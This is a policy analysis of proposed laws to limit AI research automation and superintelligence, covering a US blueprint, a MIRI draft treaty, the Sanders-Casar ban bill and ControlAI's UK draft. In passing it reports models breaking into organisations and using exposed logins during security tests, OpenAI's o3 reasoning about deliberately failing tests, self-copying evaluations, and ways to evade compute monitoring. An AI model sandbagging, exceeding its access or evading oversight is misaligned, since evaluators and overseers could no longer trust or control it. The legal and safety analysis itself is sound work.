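American proposals concentrate on measurement. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and criticises provision by provision. The blueprint would require developers to evaluate their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates AI development, and to publish how they track it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would develop ways to measure that progress. CAISI would also have to evaluate powerful models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

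Khan objects that a duty to monitor something "the field cannot yet define" can't bind anyone until a measure exists, and that the companies being measured would help design that measure. A developer can also use a model for its own research long before releasing it, so a test just before release may come after much of the acceleration in research.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give CAISI the more general task of evaluating AI systems and monitoring AI progress, with $100 million a year authorised from 2027 to 2029. The office's summary doesn't mention automated research. But large developers would have to explain how they decide on internal as well as external deployment, which would cover a model that only their own researchers use.

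Researchers have suggested what such a body could measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, along with effects on safety and oversight. The capital share should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive or companies ran larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish what they spend on running AI for research. Almost no data on this spending exist. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months, but without the starting share, that could be a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

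Chan and colleagues also discuss requiring a minimum level of human involvement, which is less severe than a ban. Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause frontier development that several companies in several countries could verify. According to The Next Web, the company argues that if one laboratory paused alone, another would take the lead. An agreement to slow or pause development would need a measure that works across companies, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the present evidence as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases".

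### Safety research by the same means

A ban on automated AI research would also stop researchers from using it to make AI safer. ControlAI's list includes generating "evaluation methods" and validating AI systems, so it covers agents that design safety tests without approval at each stage. A good purpose is no defence to the clause 7 offence. In an experiment that The Next Web describes, AI agents scored 97% on a safety problem, compared with 23% for the human baseline. If such results carry over to harder problems, a ban could delay the methods people need to control advanced AI.

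Supporters of a ban can reply that agents do best where a computer can score the answer, and that many safety questions can't be scored this way. They can also argue that a ban would mostly stop research other than safety work. In a sample week in July 2026, about 12% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI-driven research went to safety, compared with 6% for its AI research as a whole. A ban would therefore still affect safety work disproportionately. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety work depends more on people than on compute.

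Another reply is that safety researchers would not need to work as fast if everyone else slowed down too. This supports a worldwide ban well but a British ban only weakly, because developers abroad could continue while British safety researchers lost their tools. Researchers in Britain could still use AI under the draft if a person approved each material stage, but they would face the same burden of approval as everyone else.

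Parliament could exempt safety research, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention permits work on protection against poison gas. Chemical inspectors can check whether the quantity of a chemical fits its stated purpose, but AI inspectors would have no such check, because an agent that can design and run training experiments to make a model more honest can use the same skills to make it more capable. Some results would also serve both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety, but it also makes the model a better research assistant.

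## A draft treaty and a US bill: other ways to draw the line

A regulator that can't measure how much AI speeds up research could restrict things that are easier to count. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed a draft treaty that would limit training compute, chips and some kinds of research. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law that defines superintelligence by what it can do, and uses compute only for a temporary pause.

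### Limits on training and chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

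The prohibition begins at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires, and they think a limit that is too high would do enormous damage. They also note that some models near the frontier in 2025, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), were only slightly above the limit. By the time a treaty took effect, better algorithms and data would make a model trained at the limit more capable, perhaps much more.

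The lower threshold would cover a lot of ordinary work. At the efficiency and rental price assumed earlier for Meta's models, 10^24 operations cost about $1.6 million and 10^22 about $16,000, so many university projects would need permission from an international body.

The coalition would enforce these limits mainly by monitoring AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Governments would use sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers to look for existing clusters, and would track new chips from the factory. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the monitored chips to check whether their owners were training new models or only running old ones.

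If 16 H100s run at half their peak speed, they perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second. A secret cluster of that size could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 operations without approval in about two weeks, but it would need about four years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Ten such clusters in different buildings could reach 10^24 in about five months if the links between them didn't slow them down. The run would be illegal, but each cluster would be within the limit on chips, so the coalition would depend on its sales records and informants to detect it.

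The thresholds can change after the agreement takes effect. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in modifying the agreement so that it can adapt quickly. Changing it this way should be faster than amending the Chemical Weapons Convention or an Act of Congress, but it would also let two governments change the rules for everyone else.

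### Why the draft restricts research too

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the coalition would have to reduce the permitted cluster size at the same rate to keep the same degree of control. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and 0.6 of a chip after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

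The draft therefore restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or could defeat the inspections. The reasons include steady progress and the chance of another sudden discovery like the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress, and a similar discovery could come with little warning. Somebody could also find an entirely different way of building AI that needs far fewer chips.

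Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, for example from a published list. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. Unlike a list of banned methods, such a list would forbid any new method until officials added it, much as Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act forbids new drugs by default. Inspectors would also interview researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could plausibly keep track of them. Self-driving cars and other specialised applications would be exempt.

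The draft's rules on training are precise because they don't define what a dangerous model can do, but its rules on research have to. Someone must decide whether a project "advances towards" superintelligence before its results are known, which is the same kind of forecast that virologists and their funders have struggled with. For example, a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers could help forecast the weather, train a superintelligence, or both. The list of approved methods helps inspectors examine a training run, but it doesn't help them judge this kind of mathematical research.

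### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets, that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse a system that watches researchers and centralises computing.

They answer the last concern by arguing that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This argument fits poorly with the rest of their case, since they think developers are not on track to make a superintelligence obey anyone. But they believe a disobedient one would probably lead to human extinction, so that danger would still be a reason to accept these costs.

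The agreement could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might look for a research field with years of success at making AI safe, and for agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence. Until then the chips would remain, so a government that left the agreement could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to resume to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that existing AI services would stay available.

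That choice has probably become riskier since they wrote the draft. They warn that governments need to stop before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI development, because after that governments would have to control how people run finished models as well as limiting training. If Anthropic's rating of how much of its research Claude leads is even roughly right, freezing training but leaving such models in use would mean relying heavily on the treaty's research restrictions, which are the hardest part to enforce.

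### Matching people or exceeding them

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence in two ways, by how it compares with people and by its power over them. The sponsors changed their description of both between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September.

| | 3 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | Matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Exceeds human performance across "most domains" |
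| Power over people | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The earlier wording comes from a summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later wording from a press release that the Orlando Advocate reposted. Courts would apply the bill's text rather than either summary.

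The first description covers human-level AI, because a system qualifies if it only matches people, even if it doesn't match them at everything. Most researchers would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for something well beyond it. Scher and colleagues, for example, define superintelligence as substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks.

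The second description leaves out the word "match", but it would probably still cover much of what people mean by human-level AI. AI systems are much better at some subjects than others, so by the time one is as good as people at its weakest subjects, it is likely to be far better than people at most of the rest. It would then count as superintelligence before it had fully reached human level.

The result also depends on how officials count domains. Suppose they compare a system with people in 11 domains, and it does better in six, including mathematics and statistics. It exceeds humans in most domains, so it is illegal. If the officials had counted mathematics and statistics as one domain, the system would have done better in five out of ten and been legal. They would also have to choose which people to compare it with. A system could outperform the average adult at most written tasks and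 still be worse than specialists at nearly all of them.

The sponsors may want the bill to cover human-level AI. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An AI as good as the best human researchers could start that process, which is why Scher and colleagues want to stop before AGI. If so, the bill prohibits much more than its title suggests, and legislators should know that when they vote on it.

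The definition based on a system's power is as hard to test as the UK bill's, so a prosecutor would have to infer that power from the system's other skills. Dropping "undermining" at least narrows the question, because someone could have argued that a program for writing effective propaganda undermines a government.

### "Can easily be modified"

The 3 September summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited level of performance. The 23 September press release describes the definition more briefly and omits this phrase.

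Without such a phrase, a developer could stop just before the last stage of training, or add a filter that blocked certain skills, and claim the product was below the line. The phrase would also cover a model whose weights anyone could download and improve. If a law had drawn its line between DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model that DeepSeek built on it, V3 might well have counted as "easily" modifiable into an illegal system, even though DeepSeek needed skilled staff and a new training method to make R1.

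American gun law has used similar language. The federal ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, covered magazines that held more than ten rounds or that somebody could readily convert to hold more. An expert could prove that a magazine was convertible by converting it and counting the cartridges it held. To prove that an AI model could be readily modified into a banned system, the expert might have to make the modification, and if it worked, the government would have built the system it had banned. Prosecutors could instead rely on what happened when people modified similar models, but this evidence would be weakest for the models that matter most, those more advanced than any before them.

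How easy a model is to modify can also change after its release. A developer could publish a model that nobody knew how to improve, and another researcher could find an easy way to do it six months later. It is unclear from the sponsors' summary whether the model would then become illegal, or what its developer could do about the copies already released.

### Forbidden characteristics and a pause

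The bill also bans AI systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples: the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. In his statement of 23 September, Casar added the ability to develop new AI in place of humans.

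The sponsors have described the consequences of such abilities inconsistently. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the permanent ban. It also has the proposed federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if the whole system had to be eliminated. According to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, which can reasonably cover much more than a ban.

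Deception is the clearest example of the problem. A model that can play poker or write a convincing villain has some ability to deceive. If that ability alone is enough to trigger the ban, the ban probably covers every large language model on sale. A rule based on how often a model deceives its users would be narrower, but testers would need a reliable way to measure that.

"Uplift" has to be measured against a baseline, because a chemistry textbook also helps people who want to design a weapon. Without a fixed baseline like the one OpenAI uses, a law could ban a model for providing information that has been in libraries for decades.

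The pause is easier to apply. It would begin at once for AI systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and last until the government had fully staffed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had set clear rules, as Stan explains. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell such systems. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. For some earlier examples, the bill's pause and the draft treaty would treat a developer who trained the same model again like this:

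| Model | Training compute | Draft treaty | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 405-billion-parameter model | 3.8 × 10^25 | Prohibited | Paused |
| Meta's 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^24 | Prohibited | Outside the pause |
| DeepSeek's R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | Prohibited | Outside the pause |
| The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the EU's guidelines | 3.7 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Outside the pause |

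A company could respond to the pause by training more efficiently, as DeepSeek did with R1, and regulators would then have to rely on the bill's list of forbidden characteristics. The treaty's lower limit makes this harder, but it also stops far more harmless work.

The bill's pause ends when officials have finished setting up a department, whereas the treaty's ends when there is evidence that the danger has passed. A president who opposed the bill's pause could shorten it by hurrying the appointments and issuing weak rules, and the Senate could prolong it by delaying confirmation of the department's head.

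### The bill's prospects

An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty".

Opponents of sweeping restrictions often argue that China would keep developing AI while American companies stopped. According to Global News, Sanders replied that avoiding the most dangerous AI would require the two countries to cooperate, and he compared this to nuclear arms control during the Cold War. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the pause would not have to wait for them. Scher and colleagues, who also want a halt, estimated in 2025 that a unilateral American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. That time might be useful for negotiating an agreement,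 but it would not replace one.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the United Nations that week that his government would encourage superintelligence. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won the November elections. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes the Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari as still demanding a pause and a ban later that month, and saying they couldn't wait until 2027. If the bill hasn't passed when the Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to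 reintroduce it.

### Must a ban name its precursors?

Supporters of a ban disagree about how much its definition should depend on the outcome they fear. In 2025 a corporate lawyer who had worked for technology companies argued that campaigners too often asked for a ban on "systems that could cause extinction" without specifying which systems. A company could deny that its model was one of them, and nobody could prove otherwise in time. The lawyer wanted campaigners to name thresholds and precursor capabilities that an inspector could check, as arms treaties specify weights and ranges.

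One reply was that campaigners don't have to write statutes. People called the 1994 gun law the "assault weapons ban", but the law listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. The campaign could use a three-word name because legislators and their staff wrote the details. The lawyer agreed that a slogan could be short, but thought that campaigners needed an answer when a legislator asked for details, because companies would gladly supply their own if campaigners had none.

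The same gun law also supports a reply to the lawyer. Some of the features it listed affected a rifle's appearance more than the harm it could do, and powerful hunting rifles remained legal. Its terms were measurable, but manufacturers could change a rifle to comply without making it much less dangerous. Naming precursors makes a law enforceable, but the law works only if it names the right ones.

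Another participant doubted that legal precision was decisive. In this view, nuclear controls work because powerful governments fear the result and will use sanctions or even bombs to prevent it. A ban on superintelligence should therefore list the known routes to it and also forbid any route nobody has thought of yet. The lawyer answered that company lawyers will try to find a way around whatever governments sign, and that governments often give in to large technology companies.

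Both are partly right, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how the two methods can work together. Its general ban covered Novichoks before any schedule named them, while its schedules listed specific chemicals for inspectors to check. An outcome definition therefore has some use in law, but it needs a list beside it to provide warning. This matters more for superintelligence than for poison gas, because a court can still try a chemical dealer after an attack. ControlAI's draft UK bill also combines an outcome definition with a list.

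However, a list can only include routes that somebody can identify. Governments can cap training runs if superintelligence requires much larger ones, but no threshold for chips or compute would stop a clever algorithm that a few researchers could run on ordinary equipment. Governments would have to restrict the idea itself, and they could say little about a dangerous idea that nobody has had yet except where it might lead.

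## Applying the UK bill's skill definitions to existing systems

One way to judge the skill definitions in ControlAI's May 2026 draft UK bill is to apply them to existing AI systems, most of them ordinary products or experiments. No court has interpreted the definitions, so the classifications below are only one reading.

A program must first be an "AI system", which under clause 2 must be able to adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. A share-trading program that learned from past prices when to buy and sell meets this definition, as does anything built on a language model. A trading program that follows fixed rules does not, even if it moves millions of pounds an hour unsupervised.

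### Five existing systems

The American company XBOW built an AI agent that finds security flaws in websites and exploits them to prove they are real. In June 2025 it reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that rewards people for reporting such flaws. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, but the agent chose the steps that led to each break-in, so it acts "independently" in the sense of clause 5. The clause also refers to "unauthorised" access. The websites' owners have invited the agent in, but clause 5 concerns what a system is capable of, and the agent would be just as skilled if an owner withdrew permission.

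The argument would be stronger if software confined the agent to approved targets, though such limits can fail. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models compromised three organisations during security tests because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about internet access. OpenAI's models used publicly exposed login details. Clause 5 sets no minimum level of difficulty, so even using a password found online counts as a cyberattack.

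A good test of the definition of acquiring money is the small shop that Anthropic let its model Claude run in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with customers, and asked employees of Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, to fill the shelves. Claude was acting independently, because clause 5 disregards people who merely carry out a system's instructions. It lost money, starting with about $1,000, selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and ending with under $800. It would still qualify, because the definition covers a system that can "control or direct" enough money to buy services or other resources, even if somebody else provided the money.

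In a second phase, newer models and better tools mostly ended the losses. An expert would surely consider this a meaningful increase in skill. Some of the improvement came from ordinary business software, such as a customer database. A shop owner who connected similar software to an AI agent might therefore count as developing an AI system and have to take precautions.

Companion chatbots are harder to classify. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a loaded crossbow, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika chatbot, which responded warmly when he told it he was an assassin. Nobody was directing the chatbot, so it acted independently. But Chail had apparently been planning the attack before he signed up, and encouraging an existing plan is weak evidence of an ability to persuade people to act.

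The manipulation skill also counts only if it is "not materially limited by the nature of the action". A developer could argue that a filter blocking talk of violence limits its chatbot in this way and takes it outside the definition, although the filter leaves the underlying skill intact. But the definition also lists "sustained social isolation" as a harm, so a companion chatbot that persuaded users to give up their friends could qualify without mentioning violence.

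A regulator would struggle to determine whether the next version of a chatbot was materially better at manipulation, since nobody could ethically test how well it talks people into serious harm. The best data concern political opinions. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models talk to nearly 77,000 people in the UK, and further training made models up to 51% more persuasive. But clause 5 doesn't count a protected opinion as an "action", so the regulator would have to infer how well a chatbot talks people into harm from how well it changes their political opinions.

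High-risk technology includes vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm. In 2018, General Motors used Autodesk's design software to redesign a seat bracket. The software produced more than 150 options, including one that replaced eight parts with a single lighter one. Engineers set the requirements and chose the design, so the software was probably not acting independently. In 2023, researchers at Northwestern University and elsewhere published a program that designed a walking robot from scratch in 26 seconds. The program acted independently, but the robot was unlikely to cause physical harm because it was a soft block about the size of a bar of soap.

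| System | Acts independently? | Has the listed skill? | Would the next version be a material improvement? | What the developer would probably have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's security agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it broke into better-defended sites | Stop training it to hack |
| Claude as a shopkeeper | Yes | Yes, even at a loss | Yes, if it went from losses to profits | Avoid rewarding money-making in training; assess new tools |
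| Replika's companion | Yes | Unclear | Hard to test | Filter training data; avoid rewarding harmful persuasion |
| Autodesk's design software | Probably not | No, while engineers direct it | No, unless it took over whole designs | Watch for growing independence |
| The robot designer | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if it began to design dangerous robots | Assess what else it could design |

*An interpretation of the May 2026 draft. The last column assumes that ministers' regulations would follow clause 13(4) closely.*

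The two systems that best fit the definitions are a commercial security product and an AI system that ran a shop at a loss. Neither comes close to overpowering the state. The definitions are too broad mainly because clause 5 sets no minimum level for any skill and relies on the test of improvement to separate trivial cases from serious ones.

### Skills the draft leaves out

The four skills don't include a system's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown, although Sobel warned of both in the speech that Pinsent Masons quote. ControlAI's earlier amendment included escaping human oversight in its definition of superintelligence, but ControlAI left it off the list of precursor skills.

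Researchers can already measure parts of self-copying. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a set of tests covering 20 families of tasks, such as renting computing power and copying a model's weights. In 15 of them, the best model had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The skills listed in the bill cover some of this, because a model that needs to steal its own weights needs hacking skill, and one that rents a server needs money. But a model that already has access to its weights and a spare computer could copy itself without hacking skill or money.

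Deceiving evaluators is partly covered too. If a model persuaded an inspector to approve a dangerous system, the approval could be an action "contrary to public safety", and the skill would count as manipulation. Deliberately getting test answers wrong, which OpenAI's o3 reasoned about doing, might not count, because a program would mark the test and the model might never persuade anybody. Mondaq also cites research by the AI Security Institute suggesting that as models become more capable, their cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging. A law that relies on expert evaluation should probably treat the ability to deceive evaluators as a precursor, because it makes their other measurements unreliable.

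Long-term planning isn't on the list either, although an AI system needs it to carry out a long cyberattack or run a business. Clause 13(4)(c) could cover it indirectly. Under that clause, the regulations must require developers to identify and manage other abilities that are "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in a listed skill because the two share techniques, knowledge or underlying competencies.

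There is good evidence that such gains occur. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had not specifically trained Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. On that evidence, the developer of any advanced programming assistant should expect some transfer to hacking, and would have to manage the assistant's general coding and reasoning skills. An AI maths tutor that became better at long proofs might also need an assessment.

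Extending the rule to most advanced AI closes much of the gap. The rule still doesn't cover abilities that are dangerous in themselves but improve none of the four skills. For example, a model might learn to recognise when somebody is testing it without getting better at hacking or making money.

"Manage" could also mean anything from keeping a record to stopping the work. The Home Secretary would have to keep the burden proportionate to the risk of a material improvement, so the developer of a maths tutor should face a light duty. A leading developer would find the duty much harder to meet, because its customers pay for the general abilities most likely to transfer to hacking.

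### Ten gains of 7%

Clause 13 defines a material improvement as a "meaningful increase" in capacity but gives no starting point for the comparison. Suppose a system scores 100 on some measure of hacking skill and each new version scores 7% higher than the last. An expert might reasonably call each gain minor, so none would count as a material improvement. After ten gains, however, the score is 100 × 1.07^10, or about 197, nearly double the original score.

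If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, as in the AI Security Institute's tests, a 7% gain takes about 15 days. Narayan told Parliament that most recent models were substantially exceeding that trend. A developer that compared versions every two weeks would never see a large improvement, even though its models were advancing as fast as everyone else's.

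The choice of starting point matters a great deal. In the example below, the developer releases a version every three months, and the expert considers an increase of 35% meaningful, though the draft sets no such figure.

| Compared with | Result at the tenth version | First material version |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version | 7% higher | None |
| The version a year earlier | 31% higher | None |
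| The original system | 97% higher | Fifth |
| An absolute level of 180 | A score of 197, above the level | Ninth |

A yearly comparison stops a developer from splitting one large gain into many small ones, but it permits any growth slow enough to stay below the limit. The result also depends on how often the developer releases new versions. If it released one every two months, with the same gain each time, the yearly increase would be 50% and would count.

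A fixed reference, like OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021, measures all the growth since a given date. But once a system has passed the limit, every later version counts as improved, even one that hasn't changed. A company training its first model would have no original system, so the regulator would have to choose a common one. An absolute level avoids both problems and doesn't restrict weak systems, but someone has to know roughly where the danger begins, and regulators get no warning when a skill is growing quickly below that level.

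The size of an improvement also depends on the unit used to measure it. In a 32-step attack, raising the success rate at each step from 96% to 98% is a gain of about 2%, but it raises the chance of completing the whole attack from 27% to 52%. Two experts could therefore disagree about whether the same model had barely changed or nearly doubled in skill.

Clause 13(3) would let the Home Secretary prescribe a reference point in regulations, but it would count only as evidence. A fixed reference would suit the duty to take precautions, because unnecessary precautions usually do limited harm. An absolute level would be much fairer for an offence with a life sentence, and Clause 29 already uses one for emergency directions.

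### Finding flaws to repair them

In a competition that ended in August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had teams build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. A system that only repairs software doesn't gain access to anything, so it lacks the cyberattack skill as clause 5 defines it. But to prove that a flaw is real, the system often has to write an input that triggers it. Many attacks begin the same way, so clause 13(4)(c) would probably cover such a system.

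Anthropic likewise reported that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A developer could withhold the last step, which is turning a flaw into a working attack, but defenders use that step to decide which of thousands of flaws to fix first.

Making such defensive tools harder to build does more harm as AI-assisted attacks increase. In LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the Prime Minister said that Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of these attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, and that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits. Some of the increase may reflect better detection or more willingness to report.

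The draft's territorial limit makes the problem worse. Work done wholly abroad is not an offence, and clause 7 is about developing systems, so a British hospital could lawfully buy an American security agent that engineers in Britain could go to prison for training. Foreign attackers would also keep their tools. Miotti describes AI in general as vital for defence and wants to prohibit only superintelligence, but the draft would also criminalise developing some security software.

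Parliament could permit defensive work under a licence that depended on who could use the system, which networks it could reach and whether somebody kept full records. OpenAI already lets only selected testers use Astra's most advanced hacking skills. This makes misuse less likely but does nothing about the main danger the bill addresses, which is a system acting against its operators.

### Filtering out a single skill

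Clause 13 would require developers to filter their training data so that a listed skill doesn't improve. Recent experiments suggest that this can work for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They were also resistant to relearning it, even after training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

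The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Because clause 5 covers what a system can do, a filtered model connected to the internet might have the skill.

Anthropic got a smaller effect in 2025 when it filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by about a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks.

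In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This did less damage to knowledge of related subjects than removing whole documents. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. In medicine, their largest model performed as if they had trained it with about one seven-thousandth of the compute.

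All three studies removed knowledge of a subject that has its own vocabulary and literature, so they support filtering for chemical and biological weapons much better than for the other skills. None of them tried to remove hacking and keep programming, which would be harder because both require mostly the same knowledge of how software works. Persuasion is probably harder still to remove, since examples of it occur in novels, advertisements and ordinary conversation.

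Filtering also doesn't address skills that a model learns by trial and error. Claude could learn to run a shop more profitably through practice, without reading anything new about business. The rule against rewarding a listed skill in training would cover deliberate practice, but not planning or programming exercises that happened to improve the skill. If a company such as XBOW builds on another developer's model, it has no control over the data used to train that model.

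### Whether developers could know what is illegal

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits states from convicting people of acts that weren't crimes when they were committed. The European Court of Human Rights also interprets it as requiring criminal laws to be clear enough for people to foresee, with a lawyer's help if necessary, what would make them liable. The bill creates an offence with a life sentence, so British courts would take this requirement seriously.

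Courts would still tolerate some vagueness. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines unlawfully complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too uncertain, and French courts had disagreed about products like his. He lost, partly because the European Court of Human Rights expected people in business to take particular care and get advice. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal upheld the crime of gross negligence manslaughter, which carries up to life imprisonment, although a jury has to decide whether the negligence was bad enough to be criminal.

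An AI company can afford lawyers, so "meaningful increase" might well survive a vagueness challenge on its own, even if experts disagreed about it as they have about "substantially similar" drugs. A developer who sets out to improve a system's hacking knows what the training is for, but the problem is more serious for other developers because nobody can reliably predict which skills a training run will produce. A lawyer who understood the law perfectly could still be unable to tell them whether a planned run was lawful. The recklessness requirement reduces this problem, because the prosecution would have to show that a reasonable developer would not have gone ahead.

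The presumption of substantial risk in clause 8(2) raises a separate issue under Article 6, which protects the presumption of innocence. States may use presumptions in criminal law if they keep them within reasonable limits and preserve the rights of the defence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with cocaine claimed he hadn't known what was in his bag, and the wording of the drug law required him to prove this. Most of the judges in the House of Lords, then the highest court, thought the possible life sentence made this burden excessive. They read the law as requiring him only to give enough evidence to put his knowledge in doubt, after which the prosecution would have to prove that he knew.

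A court would probably treat clause 8(2) the same way, letting a developer produce evidence that an improvement had created no substantial risk. The defence for individuals in clause 22 has a similar problem because it requires them to "show" their innocence. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so if they couldn't interpret the Act in a way that complied with the Convention, they could only declare it incompatible and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

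The power to add new skills would let ministers extend the most serious offence in the bill. If a Home Secretary added long-term planning, for instance, training designed to improve it could carry a life sentence. This would include much of the current work on AI agents. Parliament would have to approve the regulations, but neither House could amend them. In 2018, the House of Lords Constitution Committee objected to ministers creating criminal offences by regulation except in exceptional circumstances.

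Drug law provides a precedent, because ministers can add a substance to the Misuse of Drugs Act and so make dealing in it punishable by life imprisonment. But they must first consult an expert council, whereas clause 5 requires no consultation. A new skill need only be one that people could reasonably regard as a sign of approaching superintelligence, a test that is easy to meet when experts disagree about what the signs are.

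ControlAI included several provisions that partly address these objections. Test results are never conclusive evidence, so a developer can contest a misleading score, but it can't rely on a good one either.

The Home Secretary would also have to review the reasoning behind the precautions at least every six months. That is very frequent for British legislation, but if the AI Security Institute's trend continues, the hacking tasks would become about 2.3 times as long between reviews.

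The self-reporting scheme would help developers who discover an unexpected skill, provided they had taken the prescribed precautions. But the offences would apply three months after royal assent, while the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme, so for up to three months a developer might have to report an accident with no protection. A related scheme would give whistleblowers immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, which covers enforcement. The offence of developing superintelligence is in Part 2, so an engineer who reported her employer's project could still be prosecuted for working on it.
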